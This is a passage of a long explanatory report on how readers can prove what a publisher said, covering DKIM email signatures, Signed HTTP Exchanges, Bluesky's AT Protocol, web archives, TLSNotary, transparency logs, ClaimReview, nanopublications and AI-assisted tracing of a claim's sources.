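People who replied on Cryptography Engineering valued the evidence. One, who claimed to have helped design DKIM, called the lasting proof a "nice unexpected perk" and doubted that the hackers behind the WikiLeaks emails knew about DKIM. Recipients can use a signature to prove that someone sent them a promise or a threat. Signatures also protect people against forgery, because an email that lacks an expected signature looks suspicious. Another commenter feared that publishing keys would lead to convincing fakes, since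 the public might trust a valid signature without knowing that the key was no longer secret.

Green's supporters answered that police can still get a warrant for a mailbox, and that anyone who wants lasting proof can sign deliberately with another tool. Deliberate signing does not help someone who receives a threat, because the sender has no reason to sign it.

Suppose the union official in the plant example had emailed the figure of 400 to the reporter in confidence. If hackers then published the reporter's mailbox, the email's signature would help to expose the official as the source. It would also help to clear the reporter if the official later denied giving the figure. Under Green's proposal, the reporter could keep that protection by timestamping the email on arrival, but few people would think to do so in time.

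Green's case seems stronger for private mail, where the sender never agreed to leave permanent proof. It does not apply to a newspaper's published articles, because a publisher has good reason to keep its words provable. Some owners of small mail systems have followed Green's advice. diziet released a program that replaces keys and publishes the old ones automatically (*DKIM*, 2023), and the owner of another domain describes doing the same in *dkim privates*.

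### Why senders adopted it

DKIM requires almost no effort from the people who write and read email. The sending server signs the message, the receiving server checks the signature, and a program that does not understand the signature ignores it. A domain needs no certificate and can start signing before anyone else does.

Senders also had a reason to start signing their mail, because spam filters treat signed mail more favourably. Even a modest advantage matters to a company that sends millions of messages. Briggs exaggerated the advantage in 2020 by claiming that signed mail almost always gets past the filters.

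In February 2024 Google and Yahoo turned this advantage into a requirement for bulk senders. Google's threshold is about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, while Yahoo gives no number. Bulk senders must:

- sign with DKIM and also use SPF, a list in the DNS of the servers that may send mail for a domain
- publish a DMARC policy, and make the visible sender's domain match one that DKIM or SPF has authenticated
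- let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click
- keep the rate of spam complaints below 0.3%.

Smaller senders need only DKIM or SPF. Mail that breaks the rules may go to the spam folder or be refused. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com in May 2025, with the same threshold of 5,000 messages a day.

Spammers have also exploited the reward for signing. In a replay attack, a spammer sends one message through a respected provider, which signs it. The spammer then resends the signed copy, unchanged, to a million people. Spam Resource's *DKIM replay attacks and what to do about them* (2022) notes that the resulting complaints damage the reputation of the domain that signed. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), a draft successor to the standard, proposes that domains sign to record that they handled a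 message, and that the signature also cover details of the message's transmission.

As a side effect of the 2024 rules, many newspapers now sign the journalism they email. If the local newspaper emails the plant article to 5,000 Gmail subscribers, it has to sign the message. A subscriber who keeps the raw email can later prove that the words came from the newspaper's domain or its mailing company's. Ordinary forwarding loses this proof because it leaves out the original headers, so the subscriber would have to send the message as an attachment.

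## Signed web pages and signed posts

A subscriber who gets the plant article by email receives a signature with it, but a reader who opens it on the newspaper's website does not, even though the address begins with "https".

HTTPS protects a page only on its way to the reader. At the start of the connection, the newspaper's server signs some setup data with the private key that matches its certificate, which proves that it controls the domain. The server and the browser then agree on temporary secret keys, and the server uses these to encrypt the page and add a check value to each piece. A correct check value shows the reader that the page came from the newspaper, because only the two computers hold the keys and the reader's own computer did not write the page. It can't show this to anyone else, because the reader could use the same keys to invent a page that says "340" and compute matching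 check values.

Signed publication would close this gap, because the newspaper would attach a signature that anyone could check later, away from its site. The main attempt to do this for web pages has nearly died out, but a system for social media posts covers tens of millions of accounts.

### Signed HTTP Exchanges

Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG) pack a browser's request and a server's response into one signed file that any other server can deliver. Ueno (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, set out Google's plan for Chrome to load such a file as if it came from the original site. For the plant article, it works like this:

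1. The newspaper's server hashes the page and puts the hash in the response headers.
2. It signs the page's address, the headers, a start time and an expiry time. This takes a special type of certificate.
3. Another company, such as Google, stores the signed file and delivers it to readers.
4. The reader's browser checks the hash, signature, certificate and times, then shows the newspaper's address in the address bar.

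The signature covers only the page's main HTML file, so a script in a separate file could change "400" on the screen without breaking the signature. The same is true of a C2PA manifest in a web page.

The expiry time can be at most seven days after the start time. The limit exists because the newspaper can't recall a signed file. If the article contained a serious error, others could keep serving the old version under the newspaper's name until it expired. After that, a browser would reject the file, but the signature would still match it. Someone who had saved both the file and the certificate could check it with their own software, much as journalists check old DKIM signatures.

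Google wanted signed exchanges to make pages load faster, not to provide lasting evidence. Its search engine could fetch an article from Google's cache while the reader was still looking at the results, without revealing the reader to the publisher. Chrome for Developers' *Signed Exchanges launched for desktop sites* reports a 41% improvement in how soon the main content appeared for one publisher, Narcity. Signed exchanges also let Google deliver a page under its publisher's address. Previously, a site had to share its certificates with the distributor for this, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare is about to make millions of web pages a whole lot faster*.

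Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed the proposal as harmful. It objected that one server could act for another site without the browser contacting the real one, and that the company delivering the copy could see what the reader was reading. The privacy objection matters less for search results, since Google already knows which result someone clicked. The first objection is harder to answer, but readers who want evidence need a signature that works without contacting the newspaper. The danger came mostly from showing the newspaper's address over a page served from elsewhere, and a signature that readers could check separately would have avoided much of it.

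Most of the services behind signed exchanges have now closed. Cloudflare (2022), whose network delivers pages for many websites, had promoted them as a way to verify a cached copy of a site. It switched off its support in October 2025 and announced the end of that support the following June (Cloudflare, 2026). Google Trust Services announced in *Signed HTTP Exchange issuance ending September 30, 2026* (2026) that it would stop issuing certificates for signed exchanges because few sites had adopted the standard and nobody was developing it further. These certificates are valid for at most 90 days, so Google's last ones should expire by the end of December.

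Google Search also has less use for signed exchanges. According to Google Search Central's *Latest documentation updates*, since 1 July 2026 Google Search has sent readers of AMP pages, a fast mobile format that once relied on Google's cache, straight to the publisher's site. Chrome may well still open signed exchanges. Can I use's *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)* lists support in Chrome from version 73, and in Edge and Opera, but in no version of Firefox or Safari. Chromium's *RendererSideContentDecoding* describes a fix that kept the feature working in Chrome's open-source code in 2025, and Google does not appear to have announced the feature's removal. But browser support is of little use if hardly any site produces signed exchanges.

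### How Bluesky signs posts

Bluesky, a social network for short public posts, signs everything its users publish. It runs on the AT ("authenticated transfer") Protocol. Each account has a repository containing all its current posts, likes and follows (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024, *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*). A post can have up to 300 characters, so the newspaper's 51-character sentence about the plant would fit.

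*Authenticated Transfer*, a draft standard (Holmgren and Newbold, 2026), specifies one signature for the whole repository rather than a separate one for that post. The signature is at the top of a tree of hashes known as a Merkle tree. Each node of the tree lists some records with their hashes, plus the hashes of the nodes below. Changing "400" to "340" would change the post's hash, then the hash of its node, then the hash of every node above it up to the root. The account's server signs the root's hash together with the account's identifier and a revision number, which produces a "commit".

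To prove that the newspaper's account contained the sentence, someone supplies the post, the nodes between it and the root, and the commit. A verifier then does the following:

1. Hash the post and look for the result in the lowest node supplied.
2. Hash that node, look for the result in the node above, and repeat up to the root.
3. Compare the root's hash with the one in the commit.
4. Check the commit's signature against the account's public key.

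The proof stays small because each layer of the tree holds on average a quarter as many records as the layer below. An account with 4⁷ = 16,384 records has a tree about eight layers deep, so about eight nodes are enough to prove any one post.

The public key comes from a directory. Every account has a permanent identifier, usually one that begins with "did:plc:", and the PLC directory lists the current public key, server and username for each of those identifiers. A username can be a domain name, such as the New York Times' @nytimes.com. The domain has to point to the identifier and the identifier's entry has to name the domain, so only someone who controls the newspaper's domain can use it as a username. If the newspaper used an ordinary free username instead, the signature would only connect the post to an account that says it belongs to the newspaper.

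### Who holds the key, and what happens to old posts

Users rarely hold their own signing keys. Kleppmann and colleagues say that Bluesky's servers keep the keys and users log in with a password, because people who managed their own keys would run a significant risk of losing them or having them compromised. A valid signature therefore shows that the account's server published the post, just as DKIM shows that a mail server sent a message, but it doesn't show who typed the post.

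Bluesky runs the servers for most accounts. In one week covered by bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026), only 2,400 of 141,490 new accounts, or 1.7%, chose an independent host. Bluesky could technically sign a post that the user never wrote for any account on its servers. The newspaper could avoid this by running its own server, which takes little more than a cheap rented machine.

The newspaper could also keep a rotation key, which controls the account's entry in the directory. By default, only the host has one, according to AT Protocol's account recovery guide. With its own higher-priority rotation key, the newspaper could replace the signing key and move to another host even if the old host refused to cooperate. A dishonest host could still forge posts until the newspaper did this.

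If the newspaper deletes the post, its server signs the root of a new tree that omits the post. AT Protocol's *Repository* says deletion leaves no trace of the previous contents. The new tree can also prove that the post is absent, because each record has only one possible place in it. But anyone who saved the post with its old proof can still show that the account once published it. The network sends these proofs in a public stream, so an archive could keep them all. In July 2024, when Bluesky had 6 million users, a server that maintained a live copy of every repository cost $153 a month.

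Likes also provide some evidence of a deleted post. Each like contains the post's hash and stays in the repository of the user who liked it, even after the newspaper deletes the original. If someone produces the exact record of the deleted post, a verifier can check whether its hash matches the one in hundreds of likes. This evidence is weaker than the newspaper's own signature, but it would be hard to fake across many established accounts.

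Changing a signing key makes saved proofs harder to check. Suppose the newspaper replaces its key in May. Its server has to sign the repository again, so a March post that is still there will pass with the new key. A proof that someone saved in March will fail with the new key, and the commit doesn't identify the key that signed it. The verifier can look up the old key, because PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) makes the full history of each "did:plc" entry permanently public. This improves on DKIM, where old public keys usually disappear. The verifier should still allow for the 72-hour window in which a higher-priority rotation key can undo a change.

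The system covers a lot of text. On 2 December 2026, bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics* listed 48,007,359 accounts and 3.48 billion posts. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues found 66.9 million identifiers in the PLC directory in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). The directory keeps entries for closed accounts, which probably explains part of the difference, so the lower figure is a better guide to how many accounts the system covers.

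Ordinary readers don't see these checks and normally rely on Bluesky's servers to make them. A screenshot of the post carries no proof.

### Evidence without the publisher's signature

If the newspaper signs nothing, a reader can still get evidence from somebody else, most easily from a web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The archive requests a page much as a browser would, stores the response with the date, and serves the copy from its own address. If it captured the plant article in March, a reader can compare that copy with the current page and see that "400" has become "340".

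This evidence depends on the archive's honesty and security, because the newspaper signed nothing. An independent archive has little reason to falsify a local news story, and US courts have accepted its captures, often with a statement from an employee about how the archive works. A missing capture is a more common problem, especially if the article is behind a paywall or the publisher blocks the archive. The replayed page can also combine text saved in March with an image or script saved in June, which can mislead readers. Copies in two independent archives are therefore much better evidence than a copy in one.

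TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, instead gets evidence from the HTTPS connection. An ordinary reader can forge a page because they hold the complete session keys. TLSNotary splits those keys between the reader and a second party, the notary:

1. The reader's and notary's computers jointly connect to the newspaper's server, each with only part of the session keys. The server needs no special software.
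2. The server sends the encrypted article.
3. The reader's software commits to that response, so it can't substitute another one later. Only then can it use the notary's part of the keys to verify the response in full.
4. The notary signs the commitment without seeing the article.
5. The reader reveals the article, or selected parts of it, to anyone who wants to check it against the notary's signature.

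The proof depends on trusting the notary, because a reader and a notary who conspired could forge any page. A fact-checker can avoid relying on someone else by acting as the notary, but then the proof may convince only that fact-checker. TLSNotary also has to run while the page is online, and it needs far more data and computation than an ordinary visit. It is most useful for pages that an archive can't reach, such as a page in the company's payroll system or a message in the reporter's webmail.

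Readers can reveal just one sentence, which protects private information but may remove essential context. If the newspaper printed "The plant closed in March with the loss of 400 jobs" as a rumour and refuted it in the next line, a proof of that sentence alone would be genuine but very misleading.

### Logs that expose silent changes

An archived copy or a TLSNotary proof establishes one version of the article, but the newspaper may have published others. Timestamps don't solve this, because the newspaper could get them in March for two versions, one with 400 jobs and one with 340, and later produce whichever proved correct.

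A transparency log prevents this by keeping every entry in a public list that can only grow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a design called SCITT that came out of work on software supply chains. In SCITT, as *Civilizational Metamaterials* (Orban, 2026) describes it, an organisation submits a signed statement to a transparency service, which adds the statement to an append-only Merkle tree and returns a receipt.

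The newspaper could log a statement with the article's address and hash. In a log with about a million entries, the receipt needs only 20 hashes of 32 bytes each (640 bytes in total) and a signature on the root. The service can also prove that an earlier tree is the beginning of the current one, so anyone who kept an old root can detect whether the service has removed or altered an entry.

If the newspaper then changed "400" to "340" without logging the new version, the page would no longer match its receipt. If it did log the new version, the log would contain both entries in order. The newspaper also couldn't log a story in June and backdate the entry to March, because the entry would come after all the others from the spring. The log would contain only hashes, so a reader would still need a saved copy to see what had changed.

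A dishonest service could show different lists to different people, so outsiders need to compare roots. A log can't expose changes by a publisher that never uses it. Browsers such as Chrome reject website certificates that lack proof of logging, but newspapers face no similar pressure to log their articles.

Bluesky's identity directory shows why such a log would be useful. The directory's operator can't forge a key change, because each one needs a signature from a rotation key. But atprotocol.dev's *PLC for You and Me* (2024) warns that the operator could hide entries, delay them or change their timestamps. AT Protocol (2026) reports that the operator removed some invalid test entries in late October 2025. The reason was harmless, but the removal shows that the "permanent" history depends on the operator choosing not to alter it.

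Independent copies of the directory now make such changes easier to spot, and Kleppmann and colleagues expected a future version to use a transparency log. AT Protocol's *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* explains that Bluesky is also handing control of the directory to an independent Swiss association. longform.social's *When the Communities Showed Up* (2026) reports that the association now formally exists.

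In the table's example, the newspaper publishes the sentence in March, in both an article and a Bluesky post. In June it quietly changes the figure in the article to "340" and deletes the post.

| Method | What it covers | What a reader can show in June |
|---|---|---|
| Signed HTTP Exchange | One HTML page | The March page, with separate software, if someone saved the signed file |
| AT Protocol | The whole account, with proofs for single posts | The deleted post, if someone saved it with its proof |
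| Web archive | One page as captured, without the newspaper's signature | The March page, if the archive captured it |
| TLSNotary | Any chosen part of the server's response, with only the notary's signature | The March sentence, if someone ran the protocol then |
| Transparency log | The signed statement, here for a whole article | That the article changed, and what it said if someone kept a copy |

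The newspaper's signature never covers the sentence by itself, although a one-sentence post comes close. If the blogger quotes the post on Bluesky, the blogger's signed record includes the hash of the newspaper's exact wording, so a reader can trace the quotation to its source. A paraphrase on an ordinary website would still have no such link to the source.

A valid record can also mislead when someone reuses it in the wrong context. Orban calls this a "Valid Credential, Invalid Context" attack, and his example is a spending authorisation reused two quarters after it was signed. Someone could similarly present a genuine article about a car factory that closed in 2019 as news about a paper mill in 2026. The signature would still be valid, so the reader would have to notice the date and the name of the plant.

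## Machine-readable records for single claims: ClaimReview and nanopublications

Two older formats, ClaimReview and nanopublications, have standard fields for who first made a claim and what it is based on. A signed Bluesky post can hold a single sentence but lacks these fields. ClaimReview, which dates from 2015, lets a fact-checker attach a verdict to one claim. Nanopublications, proposed around 2010, let a scientist publish one finding as a small separate record.

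### One ClaimReview record

ClaimReview belongs to Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines. The fact-checker puts a ClaimReview record in an article's code, where readers don't see it. Udell's *How ClaimReview metadata can better amplify the work of fact checkers* reproduces fields from a record by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The table paraphrases the claim.

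| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim reviewed | Outside New York City, 79% of the state's four-year-olds have no full-day pre-kindergarten (pre-K) |
| Who made it | Cynthia Nixon, candidate for governor of New York |
| Verdict in words | Mostly True |
| Verdict as a number | 5, on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Reviewer | PolitiFact |

Search engines used such records to show the verdict beside the link to the article.

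The numerical ratings are risky to combine because each fact-checker has its own scale. PolitiFact's "Mostly True" is 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which becomes (5 − 1)/(7 − 1) ≈ 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another record that Udell reproduces rates a senator's statement about global temperatures as "Misleading", 6 on a scale from 1 to 11, which becomes (6 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.5. A program that averaged these numbers would treat a misleading statement as half true. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the verdicts' wording to sort French and German verdicts into true, false, partially true and other, with separate rules for each language.

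Suppose a fact-checker found that the plant had lost 340 jobs. The record would contain the newspaper's sentence, the newspaper's name, the verdict "False" and the fact-checker's name. The union official would probably not appear, because the usual fields identify who made a claim, not where they got it.

### Finding the original and its paraphrases

PolitiFact's record lacks the address of the video in which Nixon made the claim. The record about the senator lists its source as "Senate floor speech" and gives a date but no address, even though the article cites the Congressional Record. With an address, a browser that opened the speech could find the fact check automatically, and software could detect that two fact-checkers had examined the same speech. Udell blamed the missing addresses on newsrooms' lack of time for data entry. His proposed tool would fill in the wording and the address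 when a fact-checker selected the claim on the original page.

Schema.org later added a way to record this by letting a claim have its own entry, with an "appearance" field for places where it occurs and a "first appearance" field for the earliest known one. *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021), which describes work at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, urged others to use these entries because they would show when somebody keeps repeating a claim. Adoption seems to have been patchy. In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) found many fields empty in records from a large ClaimReview collection, and so had to recover the original posts and their context by other means.

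For the plant sentence, a record could list the newspaper's article as the "first appearance" and the blog, the rival site and the German translation as appearances, but somebody would still have to find them. The definition reproduced in MetaCPAN's *SemanticWeb::Schema::Claim* also has no relations between claims, so a record cannot use labels such as "identical" and "paraphrased", which Zhang, Ives and Roth put on the arrows of their claim provenance graph.

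Without links, software has to match a verdict to other texts by their meaning. This works tolerably in a search engine, where a searcher can ignore a poor match. Udell found that the query "universal full-day pre-k new york" led to the same PolitiFact article as two quite different queries.

A poor match does more harm when it results in a false accusation. In November 2017, Google began listing fact-checked claims in its information panels about news publishers. According to Poynter's *Google suspends fact checking feature over quality concerns*, Google wrongly attached a Washington Post fact check to a Daily Caller story about Robert Mueller's investigation team. Google suspended the feature in January 2018 and admitted it could not match fact checks to publishers well enough.

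The plant example shows why the matching is hard. A "False" verdict on the figure of 400 should also apply to the blog's paraphrase, but not to "The plant closed in March", which is true, or to a corrected copy that says "340". Both look more like the original sentence than the paraphrase does.

Most claims never get a record, and fact-checkers mainly choose claims that look wrong. In Hüsünbeyi and colleagues' data, about 87% of the French records and 76% of the German ones have the verdict "false". A missing record is therefore no evidence that a claim is false and very little evidence that it is true.

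### Eight years in Google Search

According to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *Tech and Check*, a team at Duke University created ClaimReview with Google, Schema.org and Jigsaw, a Google offshoot. Google began labelling fact checks in Google News in October 2016 and in Search in 2017, according to Exploring the Problem Space's *A Short History of Online Fact-Checking*.

In *How we highlight fact checks in Search and Google News*, Mantzarlis (2019) reported that Google displayed the labels more than 11 million times a day, or about 4 billion times a year, drawing on a library of over 40,000 fact checks. Duke's public database, Fact-Check Insights, opened in December 2023 with more than 180,000 claims. Six months later, Ryan (2024) counted over 240,000 in *Researchers mine Fact-Check Insights data to explore many facets of misinfo*.

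Google's rules also shaped the records. Search Engine Journal's *Google Changes Eligibility for Fact Check Rich Results* reports that Google limited how many fact checks a page could contain and still get the label, a change that could disqualify thousands of pages.

On 12 June 2025 Google (2025) announced that it would stop showing ClaimReview data in search results. It dropped six other kinds of label at the same time, including estimated salaries and vehicle listings, saying they were "not commonly used in Search" and no longer added much for users. In September it removed ClaimReview from the tools site owners use to test their pages and monitor results.

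Fact-checkers had no warning of Google's decision. EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, objects in its white paper *The Great Retreat* (2026) that Google published no data to support the decision, and points out that Google had itself reported 120 million displays in the EU in the first half of 2024. A Google spokesperson told Poynter (2025) that the change affected "a very small percentage of results" and had no effect on traffic to the pages.

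Both sides may have their facts right. The 120 million displays in the EU over six months come to about 660,000 a day, which could easily be a tiny share of all searches. But traffic is a poor measure of what readers lost, because the label gave the verdict to people who never clicked and so would not be counted as visits.

In *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here's how* (2025), Full Fact tried to measure how the withdrawal affected what people see. Its example is a London rally in September 2025. The organiser said that police had estimated a crowd of three million, when their estimate was between 110,000 and 150,000. Google's summary of the fact check used a passage from deep in the page and suggested that the march was about the Iraq war and had drawn over a million people. In a small survey of searches for its recent fact checks, Full Fact found that 10–15% of the summaries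 suggested the opposite of its conclusion. Full Fact, which had lost its Google funding, did not report how often this had happened before June, so the figure does not show how much the withdrawal made things worse. A separate field for the verdict could prevent this kind of error.

### After the withdrawal

The format survived because Google never owned it. Full Fact still adds ClaimReview records to its articles, and Poynter reports that some fact-checkers use them to guide chatbots. Google also kept its database, and its *Fact Check Tools API* still explains how publishers can add records and developers can search them. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report*, for example, uses this service.

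This leaves researchers and tools partly dependent on Google, which no longer shows the records in its search results. Bill Adair, who led the Duke team, told Poynter that fact-checkers should not rely on technology companies alone to maintain such a database. Duke has its own copy, though Google helped fund it.

Google was a funder as well as a user. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google and the funds it supports provided more than a third of Full Fact's income in 2024, including £92,478 for work on structured fact-check data.

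Fact-checking itself has shrunk a little. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in June 2026, about 4% fewer than a year earlier. More than 30 projects stopped in 2025, and only 10 started. Cuts by Meta and other funders probably contributed more to this decline than the loss of the label. One week after Google's announcement, Ryan (2025) reported that the number of fact checks with ClaimReview records had already fallen by about 6%.

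### The plant sentence as a nanopublication

A ClaimReview record holds the claim in ordinary words, while a nanopublication normally breaks a claim into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, written in a standard data language called RDF. *Representing vaccine misinformation using ontologies* gives the example "trastuzumab" (subject) "treats" (relation) "breast cancer" (object).

Every nanopublication has three parts. The assertion is the claim itself. The provenance describes how the assertion came about, for instance by linking to a study. The publication information describes the record, including who created it and when. The plant sentence could look like this:

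| Part | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | the plant's closure | took place in | March 2026 |
| Assertion | the plant's closure | number of jobs lost | 400 |
| Provenance | the assertion | came from | a phone call with a union official |
| Provenance | the assertion | reported by | the newspaper's reporter |
| Publication information | this nanopublication | created by | the local newspaper |
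| Publication information | this nanopublication | created on | 2 April 2026 |

In a real record, web addresses with agreed meanings would replace most of these phrases. The address for "the plant's closure" would identify one event at one plant, so nobody could confuse the closure of a paper mill in 2026 with that of a car factory in 2019. A German newspaper could use the same addresses, and a program could then match the two papers' claims without translation. The AI summary's "laid off" would need a different relation, which would make the change of meaning visible.

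In the provenance part, the newspaper could also record the phone call, which the article never mentions, without naming the official. Readers would still have only the newspaper's word that the call took place, and a dishonest reporter could invent a call as easily as a figure.

### Hashes, signatures and servers

A nanopublication's identifier can be a Trusty URI, a web address that ends in a hash of the record's content. A SHA-256 hash takes up 43 characters of the address. The software puts the statements into a fixed order before hashing them, so changing the file's layout does not change the hash.

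If somebody changes "400" to "340", the record no longer matches its identifier. A blogger who cites the identifier therefore cites the version with 400 jobs, and readers can check that they have that version. To correct the figure, the newspaper has to publish a new nanopublication and say that it replaces the old one.

The hash does not show who wrote the record, so authors can add a digital signature. *Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications* used Nanobench to publish its records. Nanobench has forms for people who don't want to write RDF by hand. It signs every nanopublication and links it to the user's account with ORCID, a register where researchers can look each other up.

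Readers can detect changes to a record by checking it against its identifier, so they do not need to trust the server that supplied it. Tobias Kuhn and colleagues built a network on this principle, which they described in *Publishing without Publishers* (2014) and then in *Decentralized provenance-aware publishing with nanopublications* (*PeerJ Computer Science*, 2016). Independent servers store the records and copy them from one another, without a publishing company in charge. A user can collect a dataset from several servers, and if one closes, the others still have its records. A server can still refuse to supply a record. Kuhn and colleagues judged the network efficient and reliable in the 2016 article.

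### Ten million records, mostly from databases

*Search, access, and explore life science nanopublications on the Web*, from 2021, reports a total of more than ten million nanopublications. People cannot have typed many of these, since ten million records at five minutes each would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work.

Most nanopublications came from software that converted existing databases, chiefly in the life sciences. *The Implicitome*, a typical source, computed links between genes and diseases from the research literature and issued them as nanopublications in a single format, which the paper describes in full. Each record has an author and a method, but nobody considered the claims individually before publication. A reader could use the provenance to find out which calculation produced a link, which is useful, but the calculation is the same for every record in the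 set.

*Semantic micro-contributions with decentralized nanopublication services*, from Kuhn's group, argues instead that researchers should write such records themselves, and that the records should replace the article as the main publication. Nanobench was part of the group's effort to bring this about.

A later field study tested whether scientists would formalize claims. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) describes a journal special issue in which each paper consisted of a formal version of one previously published claim. Eighteen authors made 15 submissions, and most did not find the process very difficult. But they were volunteers interested in the method, and each submission covered only one claim, while an ordinary research article contains dozens.

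### What each format asks, and of whom

| | ClaimReview | Nanopublication |
|---|---|---|
| Usual author | A fact-checker, after the claim has spread | A researcher or the owner of a database |
| Form of the claim | An ordinary sentence | Usually subject, relation and object, with agreed identifiers |
| Other required content | Who made the claim, and the verdict | The claim's origin, and the record's author |
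| Protection against altered copies | None in the record | A hash in the identifier, usually with a signature |
| Main users | Search engines, platforms, researchers | Life scientists and their search tools |

ClaimReview spread further among publishers than nanopublications did because it takes little extra work. A fact-checker has already written down the claim, the speaker and the verdict, and only needs to copy them into a form. Google displayed the result to millions of people, but most of the public benefit depended on Google's search page and fell sharply when that page changed.

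Nanopublications have never had a user of Google's size, so their network has not been tested by the loss of one. Its design should cope better with the loss of a server, since copies and signatures remain valid wherever they are. But ClaimReview's main problem when Google withdrew the label was losing the display that put fact checks in front of readers, which a network of servers does not replace. The records, which covered more than 250,000 fact checks at the time, are still available.

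### Whether formal records lose hedges and context

In the plant sentence, the reporter wrote that the factory closed "with the loss of" 400 jobs, which does not quite mean that the closure caused every loss. Anyone writing the claim formally has to choose a relation, and "caused the loss of" would be a stronger claim than the reporter made. If the reporter had written "about 400", the record would need another statement to mark the number as approximate.

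*Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues, 2013) proposed letting authors write assertions as English sentences instead of RDF. The sentences had to be "absolute", which meant leaving out words such as "probably" and recording uncertainty elsewhere in the nanopublication. This helps software group statements about the same finding, but anyone who copies only the assertion gets a more confident claim than the scientist made.

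Still, the formats can hold a hedge if somebody enters it. *The Semanticscience Integrated Ontology (SIO) for biomedical research and knowledge discovery* shows an assertion that links a gene to a disease and includes the p-value, a measure of how surprising the result would be if only chance were at work. The template in the field study has a slot for qualifiers such as "generally". *A Unified Nanopublication Model for Effective and User-Friendly Access* (2020) turns paragraphs of an article, and reviewers' comments on them, into linked nanopublications. This keeps the original prose, but software can process less of its meaning.

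A machine-readable record can preserve a claim's hedges more easily than its context. Schema.org acknowledges in its definition that many claims make more sense where they originally appeared. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) examined datasets of claims that researchers use to test fact-checking software and found that over half of the claims may be impossible to judge without looking up further evidence, and many remain so even with it.

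Yi's study tests the loss more directly. One example is a post with accurate figures on American poverty that encouraged readers to credit Donald Trump for a fall and blame Joe Biden for a rise. The post left out the pandemic and the temporary relief payments. Yi gave short records, each with a claim and a little context, to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models could often work out what readers would conclude, but they were much worse at identifying how a claim misled, particularly when it did so by omission. A better model might guess more of the missing facts, but it could not check them against the record.

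The objection therefore applies to many actual records, but not to formal records in general. In practice, each hedge requires another decision from the author, and it helps only if the people who use the record also retrieve the hedge.

### Letting AI do the encoding

Language models could take over most of this work. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues used them to extract six types of evidence from fact-check articles, such as expert testimony, official records and eyewitness accounts, and to write a justification connecting the evidence to the verdict. The ClaimReview records did not contain this detail, so the team collected the full articles, using a separate program for each fact-checker's website. People and another model checked the results, and the team considered them reliable. One of their tools was GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the effort of filling in fields is no longer a good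 reason to reject formal records.

The risk of inaccuracy is a better reason for caution. Encoding a sentence is a kind of paraphrase, and the models that Belem, Wu and colleagues tested often made scientific findings sound more certain when paraphrasing them. Newer models may do this less. A sensible precaution is to store the original sentence beside the assertion, as the summarising system in *Attributable by Construction* does, so readers can compare them.

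Someone also has to take responsibility for the record. If the newspaper's software encoded and signed every sentence, the signature would cover interpretations that no editor had read. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, where an approval of one wording remains attached after an edit changes the meaning.

If claims are easy to encode, there is also less reason to store the encoded versions. A former Google employee who worked on ClaimReview argued in Indicator (reposted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*) that AI-powered search no longer needs publishers to put the claim and the rating in separate fields, because it can extract both from the article. The misleading summaries that Full Fact found suggest that Google's search could not yet do this reliably in September 2025, but models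 have improved a lot since.

A model could produce both assertion rows of the plant table from the published sentence. Even a better model could not produce the row about the phone call, because the article doesn't mention the call and only the reporter and the union official know about it. The reporter would have to add that row, which might take half a minute.

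## Finding a claim's source after publication

Most text on the web has neither a signature nor a nanopublication, so a reader who wants to know where a claim came from has to trace it back from the text itself. Software can now do much of this tracing, even through paraphrases and translations, but the result is an inference, and every step can introduce an error.

### Tracing the AI summary step by step

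Suppose a reader has only the AI summary, "The company laid off 400 workers when it closed the plant this spring". A tracing tool would do the following:

1. Split the sentence into claims that it can check separately, here "The company closed the plant this spring" and "The company laid off 400 workers". It also fills in what the sentence takes for granted, such as the company's name and the year.
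2. Search for earlier statements of each claim.
3. Test whether each passage it finds supports the claim. The newspaper's sentence supports the closure and the figure of 400, but not "laid off".
4. Put the supporting passages in order of date. The newspaper's article comes first, followed by the rival site and the blog.
5. Merge copies that share an origin. The rival site quotes the newspaper and the blog links to it, so the three pages count as one source.

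If everything works, the tool names the newspaper as the earliest known source and reports that it found no source for "laid off".

Existing systems do parts of this. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about a set of research papers. The tool extracts claims and evidence from the papers in advance, extracts them from each answer as a model produces it, and matches the two sets. *TROVE* also works within a given collection of documents and allows one sentence to have several sources. The search is easy in a fixed collection but is often the hardest step on the open web.

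How well the third step works depends on how much the wording has changed. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write answers and label how each sentence related to its source. The models did well with quotations but struggled with inferences. A tool should therefore match the rival site's quotation easily but have more trouble with "The town has lost its largest employer", which can be inferred only by combining the plant article with a list of local employers.

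### Searching the web for an article's sources

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the claim provenance graph in 2020, also built a model to infer these graphs. The model extracted possible sources from the text and tested whether one statement entailed another. They reported initial success on two datasets, but the model could identify only a website, such as cbsnews.com, not the article.

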